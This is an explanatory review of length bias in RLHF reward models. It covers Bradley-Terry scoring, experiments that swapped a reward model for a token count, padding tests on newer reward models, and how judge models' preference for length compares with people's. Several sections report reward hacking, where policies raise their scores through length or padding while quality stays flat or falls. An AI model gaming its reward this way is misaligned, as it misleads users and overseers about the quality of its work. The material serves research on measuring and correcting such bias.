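# Length bias and turn-count incentives in reward models trained on human preference comparisons

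## How comparisons between answers become a reward, and what "longer" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. A person compares two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any reply a single score, and then train an assistant to write replies that score well. This allows training for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. One well-documented weakness is length bias, in which reward models often give longer replies higher scores regardless of quality, and training on those scores makes assistants wordy. A newer question is whether the same kind of training can also reward an assistant for keeping the conversation going.

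*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of reward in use in 2026. Verifiable rewards, such as unit tests, are the standard where a program can check the result. Rubrics, which are written criteria that a judge model applies, cover some open-ended tasks. Preference reward models remain valuable where developers can neither verify quality nor write it down in full.

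### From a choice to a score

The method took its modern form in work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. In some tasks, people found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score. The agents needed human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment, because a reward function fitted to the comparisons supplied the reward the rest of the time. The scheme is the same for language models, except that people compare two replies instead of two clips.

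To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69 people in 100 would choose A. During fitting, each human choice has a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.37; if the person chose B, it is 1.17. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss, which widens score gaps where people agree and narrows them where people are split.

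Christiano and colleagues compare the result to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the same choice as well as any other pair 0.8 apart. This does no harm as long as training only compares replies to the same prompt.

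A reward model's single score combines everything that influenced the annotator's choice. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's online course lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among these influences, along with the annotator's psychology and the interface they used. The fitting procedure doesn't separate them, so if annotators slightly preferred longer replies, for good reasons or bad, that preference becomes part of the score.

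### From a score to a policy

The language model being trained is called the policy. Its objective is the average score of its replies minus a KL penalty. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. Developers include the penalty because the starting model already writes sensible text, and because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike anything in its training data.

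Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an extra network, the value function, to estimate what score to expect. It makes replies that score above the estimate more probable and those that score below it less probable, and it clips each update to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. It draws a group of replies to the same prompt, 16 in the experiments of Baldo and colleagues, and uses the group's average score in place of the estimate.

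Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. It rests on a known result about the objective just described. For any reward r, the best possible policy has this form, where x is the prompt, y a reply and "start" the starting model:

π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Solving the equation for the reward gives r as β times the logarithm of π/π_start, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both replies answer the same prompt. This gives a loss that developers can apply directly to the policy. It pushes the chosen reply's probability, relative to its probability under the starting model, above the same ratio for the rejected reply. Skipping the reward model does not remove the length problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth,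 Fein and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens when developers try to remove a single bias from a reward, cites earlier findings of wordiness under both RLHF and DPO.

### How a slight lean in the data grows

The same equation shows why a small regularity in the comparisons can become a large one in the assistant. Suppose people who see two equally good replies choose the longer one 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score gap of about 0.2. Now take a starting model that is equally likely to produce either reply. Under the best policy, the odds of the longer reply are e^(0.2/β):

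| β | Odds of the longer reply | Chance of the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | about 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.02 | more than 20,000 to 1 | almost 100% |

With β at 1, the policy reproduces the human split. At 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in an experiment with a small Llama model, a 55–45 preference becomes a near-certain choice of the favored answer. Real training runs stop well short of this theoretical optimum, so these numbers indicate the direction of the effect, not its size. Training rewards the policy for producing whichever answer scores higher, even by a slight margin, rather than for matching the proportions in the data. The KL penalty only sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting model to do so.

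The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of replies identically and still produce different policies. Reward models are usually graded on how often they pick the reply that people preferred, and this test cannot detect the difference in score size.

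GRPO can also amplify small differences in score. Its original version divides each reply's margin over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If three of four equally good replies score 1.00 and the longest scores 1.04, the longest reply's margin is only 0.03. But the standard deviation is about 0.017, so the signal after division is 1.73. The signal would be exactly the same if the longest reply had scored 5.00. When replies hardly differ in quality, a trivial difference in score can therefore affect the update as much as a large one. Baldo and colleagues leave the division out of their own training.

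They nevertheless saw a habit spread when they trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model fitted to preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One such opening is harmless, and a psychologist comparing two replies might have no reason to mark it down. Each comparison covers only one pair, so nobody judges the effect of most replies beginning the same way.

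Growth of this kind becomes reward hacking when the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or gets worse. Detecting it requires a second measure of quality that is not used in training. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write short stories, with the reward score as the only training signal, and checked it against an outside benchmark. The score kept rising over 200 training steps, while the benchmark result peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

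The best-known demonstration comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, and Lambert explains how it worked in *Lecture 9* of the same online course. Asking people to judge at every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled the comparisons instead. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the researchers optimized replies against the small models only. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, which means drawing N replies and keeping the one with the highest score. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. The fall came later and was more gradual when the small model was bigger. Because a reward model replaced human judgment in this experiment, the curves don't show when real users would become less satisfied.

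Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward has become better at the wrong thing and may score well on new prompts too, so testing it on more prompts of the same sort would not reveal the problem. Lambert regards length as the surface feature that raises reward models' scores the most and that training can most easily exploit.

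### Reply length, turn count and total text

"Longer" can refer to three quantities. Reply length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one assistant message. Turn count is the number of assistant messages in a conversation. Total assistant text is the average reply length multiplied by the turn count. A change that raises one of these may well lower another.

A user who wants to cancel a flight might need to know four things: the deadline, the fee, where to find the form and how long the refund takes. The assistant could handle this in several ways.

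| How the assistant answers | Average reply length | Turn count | Total text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one reply | 400 tokens | 1 | 400 tokens |
| One fact at a time, briefly | 60 tokens | 4 | 240 tokens |
| One fact at a time, with pleasantries | 150 tokens | 4 | 600 tokens |

The single long reply saves the user three turns. It contains more text than the four brief replies but less than the four chatty ones. A user who complains that an assistant "goes on too long" might mean any of the three columns, and fixing one could make another worse. For example, an assistant trained to keep its replies under 100 tokens would have to spread the same information over several turns.

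The usual reward model scores only one of these quantities directly. Its input is the conversation so far plus one candidate reply, so the score doesn't reflect anything that happens afterwards, such as whether the user had to ask again or left satisfied. Standard training also leaves out what follows the reply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, in which the reply has no influence on the next prompt. According to Lambert, annotators usually compare only the final turn, even when the data consist of longer conversations.

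A preference for long replies is therefore not necessarily a preference for long conversations. In the flight example, a reward model with a length bias would score the 400-token reply above the 60-token one at the first message, and training on it would cut the turn count from four to one. Training can also increase the number of turns without measuring it. For example, if annotators like replies that end with a friendly question, the reward model will score such endings higher, users will tend to answer the questions, and conversations will get longer.

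Turn count enters the training signal explicitly only when developers train on whole conversations, often with a user simulator (a language model that plays the user), and add up rewards across turns. The sum is called the return, and it can depend on the number of turns. A turn-count incentive is anything in the training signal that explicitly or indirectly rewards more or fewer turns, independent of how well the assistant serves the user. A follow-up question that the assistant needs to ask in order to help is not evidence of such an incentive.

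### Length bias as a difference at fixed quality

For single replies, length bias is a tendency to score longer replies higher at the same quality. Good replies are often longer for good reasons, so a correlation between length and score does not establish length bias. If a patient asks for the common side effects of a drug, a reply that lists all five in 200 tokens deserves a higher score than one that lists two in 80. If padding the better reply to 300 tokens, by restating the question and repeating the list at the end, raises its score further, that further increase is length bias.

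*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) puts the idea into a formula by splitting the reward into a quality part and a part proportional to length:

r(x, y) = r_quality(x, y) + ρ · length(y)

With ρ at 0.002 per token, the 100 tokens of padding would add 0.2 to the score, the same gap as in the 55–45 example above. Treating the bias as linear is a simplification, since it may well level off or reverse for very long replies.

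Lamparth and colleagues offer a more general definition, in which a feature of a reply is spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. Length often does not cleanly meet this condition. An explanation may be long partly because it includes the steps that make it useful, in which case its length reflects some real quality as well as padding. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features make a reply better and which merely accompany better replies. Any estimate of length bias therefore depends on a further assumption about what counts as equal quality.

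Not all papers use the term "length bias" this strictly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the bias as high scores for long replies regardless of helpfulness, which agrees with the definition here. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the term to the rank correlation between length and reward, and reports that this correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after a correction to the scores. Either correlation could occur without any length bias, if the longer replies in the sample were better by enough to explain it, or with considerable bias, if they were not.

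One way to approximate a comparison at fixed quality is to include length in the statistical model. Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares the replies of different language models, can fit the Bradley-Terry formula with an added term for relative reply length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this option to compare training methods without changing the replies or the judge's decisions. However, the adjustment removes anything correlated with length, which may include some genuine completeness. Padding a reply and scoring it again avoids this problem because it changes the length but not the information. But this test measures the response to only one kind of padding, and it cannot show how much of a reward model's ordinary preference for long replies is not justified by quality.

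## Experiments that replaced the reward model with a length count

By 2023 several research groups had noticed that RLHF made replies longer, and most of them had dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the improvement from RLHF came with the extra length. In one experiment they dropped the reward model altogether and rewarded the policy for the number of tokens it wrote. They worked with three public collections of comparisons:

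| Collection | Task | Source of the preferences | Average reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Open-ended questions | Human annotators | 169 tokens |
| Stack | Technical questions from StackExchange | Upvotes on the site | 236 tokens |
| RLCD | Conversations with an assistant | Automatic | 45 tokens |

In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair under different instructions, and those instructions determined which reply was labeled as better, without anyone comparing the two. For example, the prompt for the reply that was meant to lose might have "generate unhelpful outputs" added to it.

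For each collection, the researchers trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a policy. Both started from Llama-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. They evaluated the policies with AlpacaFarm, which prompts OpenAI models to act as 12 different annotators choosing between two replies. On 500 held-out prompts per collection, these simulated annotators chose the trained policy over the starting model 58% of the time on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The average reply also grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

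### Comparing replies of similar length

To measure how much the reward score rose for reasons other than length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the replies by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared each bucket's average score before and after PPO. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more replies, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

As an invented example with two length buckets, suppose the starting model writes 80 short replies with an average score of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1, for an overall average of 0.2. After training, it writes 20 short replies averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1, for an overall average of 0.9. The average rises by 0.7 overall but by only 0.1 within each bucket, so about 14% of the improvement comes from higher scores at a given length, and the rest comes from writing more long replies.

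| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is based on few direct comparisons, because PPO had lengthened the replies so much that hardly any buckets contained replies from both models. The researchers repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the KL penalty, which kept WebGPT replies to about 120 tokens. The share not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because the starting model's replies were already close to the maximum length, so PPO could not lengthen them much.

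The bucket analysis counts any extra reward a longer reply gets for covering more as an effect of length, so these shares don't measure length bias in the strict sense. The low figures for WebGPT and RLCD mean only that training raised the score mostly by making replies longer, whether or not the added text was useful.

### A reward that counts tokens

If most of the gain came with length, a reward for length alone might do nearly as well as a learned reward model. Singhal and colleagues tested this with the following formula, where L is a target length:

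R\*(y) = 1 − | length(y)/L − 1 |

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. In trials, these values made replies longer without letting them run on. On WebGPT, a 100-token reply scores 1 − |0.64 − 1|, or 0.64. A 156-token reply scores 1, and a 200-token reply scores 0.72 because it overshoots the target. The score depends only on the reply's length and the target, so a wrong answer of 156 tokens also scores 1.

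The researchers ran PPO with this reward, with and without the KL penalty. As a further control, they drew eight replies from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, with its average reply length in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
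| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight untrained replies | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward's win rate was within two percentage points of the learned reward model's on every collection. With 500 prompts, the sampling error on each win rate is about two points, so the test couldn't distinguish the two methods.

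The simulated annotators may themselves favor longer replies, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. If so, both methods could win because of length, and their near-tie would be little evidence about quality. On WebGPT and RLCD, the two control rows show that the annotators were responding to something besides length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight untrained replies averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length won 56% with 118 tokens. On RLCD, replies of 98 tokens did much better than replies of 163. On Stack, however, all four methods finished within two points of one another at almost the same length, so a preference for long replies could explain the whole result.

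Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains why a reward based only on length, surprisingly, improved content at all. The easiest way to lengthen a reply is to repeat things, but the starting model rarely repeats itself at length, so repetition incurs a large penalty. Adding description or detail incurs a smaller one. Their hypothesis fits the weaker results on WebGPT and RLCD without the penalty.

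The experiment undermines a common form of evidence. A developer who reports that RLHF beat the starting model 58% to 42% has not shown that the reward model captured what people value in an answer, because a token count can produce a similar result. The experiment doesn't prove that the learned reward models captured only length, and the Stack figure of 53% suggests that at least one of them captured a good deal more.

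### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues then changed one part of the pipeline at a time to find where the length came from. Four of the changes affected PPO:

- They tripled the KL coefficient, from 0.04 to 0.12.
- They standardized the reward, subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation.
- They added a length term to the reward, (1 − length/N) × σ, where σ is the running standard deviation of the reward and N is roughly the starting model's average length. With N at 50 tokens, as on RLCD, a 100-token reply loses one standard deviation.
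- They removed replies above a length limit from each batch and put randomly chosen replies from the same batch in their place, so that no update would encourage the long ones.

On WebGPT, three of these changes cut the average reply from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. But in every run that worked, replies were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward score was lower than under ordinary PPO. The simulated annotators never preferred the result to ordinary PPO, with win rates between 41% and 49%. Several runs failed. With the length penalty, the reward rose during training only on RLCD, and with long replies removed, it rose only on WebGPT. These results suggested that the policies had few ways to raise their scores other than writing longer replies, and that the reward models were probably the source of the problem.

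The researchers therefore tried three changes to the reward models' training data. Length balancing discards comparisons until, at each length difference, the longer reply wins as often as the shorter one. For example, it leaves as many pairs in which the winner is 20 tokens longer as pairs in which it is 20 tokens shorter. Random pairing adds comparisons in which a reply to the question asked, even one that annotators had rejected, beats a good reply to a different question. The third change keeps only about half of the comparisons, chosen from those on which an earlier reward model was least confident.

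The next table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. It also gives the correlation between length and score among eight replies to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
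| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence half | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the length correlation, but accuracy fell almost to chance. A rule that always picks the longer reply is right 55.7% of the time. The ordinary reward model beat that rule by only about six points, and the balanced model did worse than the rule. Some loss is expected, because the test comparisons also favor longer replies and a model that ignores length can't benefit from that. Balancing also leaves less training data. Still, the size of the drop suggests that the ordinary model had learned little about WebGPT answers apart from their length.

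Lamparth and colleagues cite another drawback of length balancing, which Bu and colleagues reported in 2025. Balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators do favor the longer reply.

Random pairing was the only change that reduced the correlation on every dataset without reducing accuracy, although it did not target length. The resulting policy beat ordinary PPO 58% of the time on Stack, but 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

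The best result came from balancing the Stack data. The policy's replies averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the 257-token replies of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Training on preferences can therefore improve a model while shortening its replies, at least when the comparisons contain other patterns that a reward model can learn. The result also makes it less likely that the annotators simply chose the longer reply on Stack. But balancing did not work on RLCD, where the correlation barely changed and the policy won only 44% of the time.

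### How a slight skew becomes a strong one

The longer reply wins 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. These majorities are modest, and WebGPT has the smallest one but the highest correlation between length and score. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual comparisons through five passes over the training data. After each pass they recorded the margin, which is the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's. A large positive margin means that the reward model is confidently right about that pair, and a large negative margin means that it is confidently wrong.

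Most margins stayed close to zero, so the reward models learned little from most of the comparisons. When Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by margin, they found that the share in which people had preferred the longer reply rose steadily with the margin. People had usually chosen the longer reply in pairs that a reward model ranked correctly by a wide margin, and the shorter reply in pairs that it ranked incorrectly by a wide margin. The researchers conclude that a small set of "easy" comparisons, which length alone can settle, may have an outsized influence on the reward model.

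A weak preference for longer replies can produce a strong correlation between length and reward. Suppose that the longer reply wins 557 of 1,000 comparisons and the reward model finds no other usable pattern. Scoring replies by length still reduces its loss a little, because the longer reply wins more than half the time. Among replies to any one prompt, the score will then depend only on length, so the correlation will be close to 1. WebGPT's correlation of 0.72 is thus compatible with annotators who cared only slightly about length, or who cared about things that happened to accompany it, because the correlation reflects how little else the reward model had learned to use.

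Policy training then amplifies the skew again. Lamparth and colleagues credit Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) with showing that RLHF greatly magnifies a slight length skew in the preference data.

In smaller checks, Singhal and colleagues found that DPO also lengthened replies, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than one with 7 billion, so size did not appear to be the main obstacle. When they trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, the correlation with length was about −0.3, and PPO did not make replies longer. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so the direction of the length bias seems to depend on what the annotators were judging.

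Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, used it to score 4,000 replies, and also found that longer replies tended to score higher. Across reward models built on three base models, the rank correlation between length and score ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. The researchers calculated these correlations over a whole evaluation set, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for replies to a single prompt. Under ordinary PPO, average length on the same prompts rose by 34% for one model but only 7% and 2% for the other two.

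Shen and colleagues also trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, once with a KL penalty and once without. The model trained without the penalty wrote summaries more than four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time. The added length made the summaries worse, since a summary is supposed to be short. They then designed a reward model that separates length from quality.

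### Newer reward models and padded answers

The reward models in these experiments were small and trained on narrow sets of comparisons. *One Bias After Another*, a March 2026 study, tested five other reward models, four of them recent and close to the best available. It used grade-school mathematics problems because a correct solution can be short or long.

The researchers had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempt each problem 100 times. They checked the answers and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at two to three times the length, with instructions to keep the answer the same. On average, the correct solutions had 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the padded correct ones 477. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the original correct solution above the incorrect one, and how often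 it did so for the padded version. If length alone made no difference, the two rates would be equal.

| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the two solutions were similar in length. Its success with padded solutions came from the padding, not from recognizing correct mathematics. The four newer models usually identified the correct solution, but padding lowered their success rate by 8 to 25 percentage points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness, and the study suggests that they overcorrected.

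It is reasonable to score a padded solution lower, because a reader who wants the answer to a simple sum is worse off with 477 words than with 171. The study's objection is only that padding should not push a correct solution below an incorrect one. The effect can't all be attributed to length, because a rewrite by a language model also changes wording and structure. The test also covers only mathematics, where unnecessary words are easy to identify.

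On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with a wide range of prompts, all five models still tended to score longer replies higher. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. Such a correlation can arise without length bias, so it does not contradict the mathematics results.

The study's closest equivalent to the 2023 measurements used 64 replies to each of 512 general prompts and calculated the correlation separately for each prompt. The newer models averaged between −0.06 and 0.13, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for the ordinary reward models of Singhal and colleagues. Part of this drop must come from the prompts and the model that wrote the replies, rather than from better reward models, because DeBERTa, which padding helped so much, also averaged only 0.17 here.

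Training with a newer reward model can still make outputs longer. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, from September 2026, includes runs in which the only reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that scored padded solutions lower. Average output grew by roughly a tenth, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens for the language model Qwen3-4B and from 6,571 to 7,199 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Average benchmark scores also rose, from 20.5 to 32.0 and from 43.0 to 60.3 respectively.

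The token counts include the reasoning that the models write before they answer, so they don't measure how much longer the visible replies became. Reasoning can also grow without any length bias in the reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that it grows even when a program checks the final answer, because more reasoning slightly raises the chance of being correct. The increase of a tenth is also far smaller than on WebGPT in 2023, where replies more than doubled in length.

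Replies also get longer when a rubric replaces the reward model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, and its replies became, on average, 2.8 to 4.1 times as long on medical questions and 1.6 to 2.4 times as long on science questions. The larger increases came when a weaker model checked the replies against the rubric. In the rubrics they analyzed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted material. In the medical run with the stronger checker, judge models preferred the trained model's reply on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's reply on 78% when they did not.

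## What people and model judges prefer: longer replies and more turns

A reward model that scores long replies highly may be reproducing people's actual preference or exaggerating it. Finding out which requires comparing the model's choices with people's. This section also covers judge models, because developers use them to rank assistants on leaderboards and to label comparisons in place of annotators.

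### How often the longer reply wins

In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people and three judge models compare spoken replies from voice assistants, and measured length by audio duration. The table shows how often each evaluator chose the longer reply, and how many percentage points higher that was than for the shorter reply.

| Evaluator | Longer reply chosen | 95% interval | Gap |
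|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 53.6–59.3% | +12.9 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 55.2–59.0% | +14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 50.1–53.9% | +4.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 56.7–60.6% | +17.3 |

The results are good evidence that people and most judge models favor longer spoken replies, but weak evidence about which favor them more. Du and colleagues conclude that judge models overvalue length more than people do, citing the gap of 17.3, which is the largest of the three judges' gaps. Gemini favored longer replies less than people did, and the intervals for the other two judges overlap with the one for people.

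*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides a firmer comparison because people and model judges assessed the same pairs of written replies. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose one reply or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and a second person reviewed the choices. Twelve judge models did the same task, with each pair shown in both orders. On average, the judges chose the longer reply 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. Ten of the twelve judges favored longer replies more than people did.

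In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60.2% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41, and a 64.9% preference to about 0.61. A reward model trained on these judges' choices could therefore learn a length bias about 50% stronger than it would learn from the annotators' choices.

The judges' extra preference for longer replies came mainly from pairs in which one reply was much longer than the other. On overall quality, judges and people differed by 0.2 points when the replies were within 25% of each other in length, but by 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. The extra preference was largest for naturalness (6.5 points) and smallest for relevance (1.4). It was 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but in Hindi, where annotators chose longer replies especially often, the judges chose them slightly less often than people did. Mikhailov and colleagues point out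 that the longer replies also differed in content, so the figures do not isolate the effect of wordiness.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate the effect of wordiness by rewriting replies. A language model made a reply wordier, then rewrote the wordy version to make it plain again. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite and the original, helps cancel out side effects of the rewriting. Four reward models and three judge models assessed the pairs, and three people voted on each of 100 pairs. The models preferred the wordy version 60.1% of the time. Of the features tested, wordiness and vagueness were the two on which the judge models' choices departed furthest from the human majority.

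The study also reports that biased features correlated with a reward model's choices at +0.36 and with people's choices at −0.12. These figures average five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), so they show that the models' preferences differed from people's overall but do not measure length alone. The rewriting also did not fully hold information fixed. In the published example, the plain reply lists three benefits of exercise, while the wordy one adds details, some of which a reader might reasonably want: jogging and cycling, a duration of 30 minutes a day and a stress hormone.

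Newer judges also tend to rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, after adjustment for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the order of presentation. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers themselves, so the study cannot show whether they would have ranked the longer ones as highly.

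### The argument that length carries information

A preference for longer replies may simply be a preference for what they contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, develop this argument by dividing a reply's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply, estimated with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. Repeating a sentence adds length but hardly any entropy, because the repetition is predictable. On this account, length affects preferences mainly because longer replies usually have more information mass.

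Hu and colleagues tested desirability and information mass separately. They asked GPT-4 to answer the same instructions in different ways, and a GPT-4 judge compared each answer with GPT-4's ordinary one. First they changed desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. The ordinary answer pasted three times had a win rate below 50%, despite its extra length. Answers GPT-4 filled with broad, unrelated details also lost clearly. Then they changed information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones.

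The results show that the judge does not reward all additional text, but they do not establish that it rewards length only as far as it helps the reader. Text pasted three times is about the easiest padding to recognize, and the judge might still favor subtler padding. In the second test, length and information rose together, so the judge could have been responding to either. Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is rather than how useful it is, so a surprising but irrelevant fact adds as much entropy as a relevant one. Because the judge was GPT-4, its choices are evidence of that model's preferences, not people's.

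Bu and colleagues argued in 2025 that how long a reply people want depends on the question. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia wants one word, while someone who asks how to appeal a parking fine may want several paragraphs. A reward model that ignored length could not account for this difference, which is consistent with the failures they found after length balancing.

The usual response to these arguments is that model judges favor length more than people do. If length were only a sign of information that both groups valued equally, judges and people should favor long replies to the same extent. In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, they did so when the replies were similar in length, but not when one was at least twice as long as the other. Hu and colleagues themselves describe GPT-4 preferring a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a shorter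 answer. Ansari and colleagues cite a more extreme result from Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), in which some judges still gave long clinical answers high scores after the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions, so the information in the answers cannot explain those scores.

Extra length also tends to add less and less information. Du and colleagues tracked the density of new content over three turns of spoken dialogue and report that later replies were longer but proportionally less of their content was new. For GPT-4o Realtime, the density fell from 98.8 at the first turn to 77.5 at the third. It also fell for the other ten speakers tested, including a human baseline.

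Mikhailov and colleagues found that people chose the longer reply about 10 percentage points more often than an even split, and model judges about 15 points more often. People share roughly two thirds of the judges' preference for length, and the remaining third is excess. Even the shared part may include some length bias, because a hurried annotator may mistake a long reply for a thorough one. Separating that bias from a sound preference would require checking whether the longer replies served readers better, for example by testing what readers learned from them.

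### Removing length from a leaderboard

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard for assistants in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares an assistant's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The assistant's score is its average chance of winning. The designers originally made no correction for length because the data they analyzed showed that people had a similar preference for longer answers. Once the leaderboard became popular, it turned out that developers could exploit the judge's preference for length much further than a person's.

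Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore ask what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions, in which the chance that assistant m beats baseline b on instruction x is:

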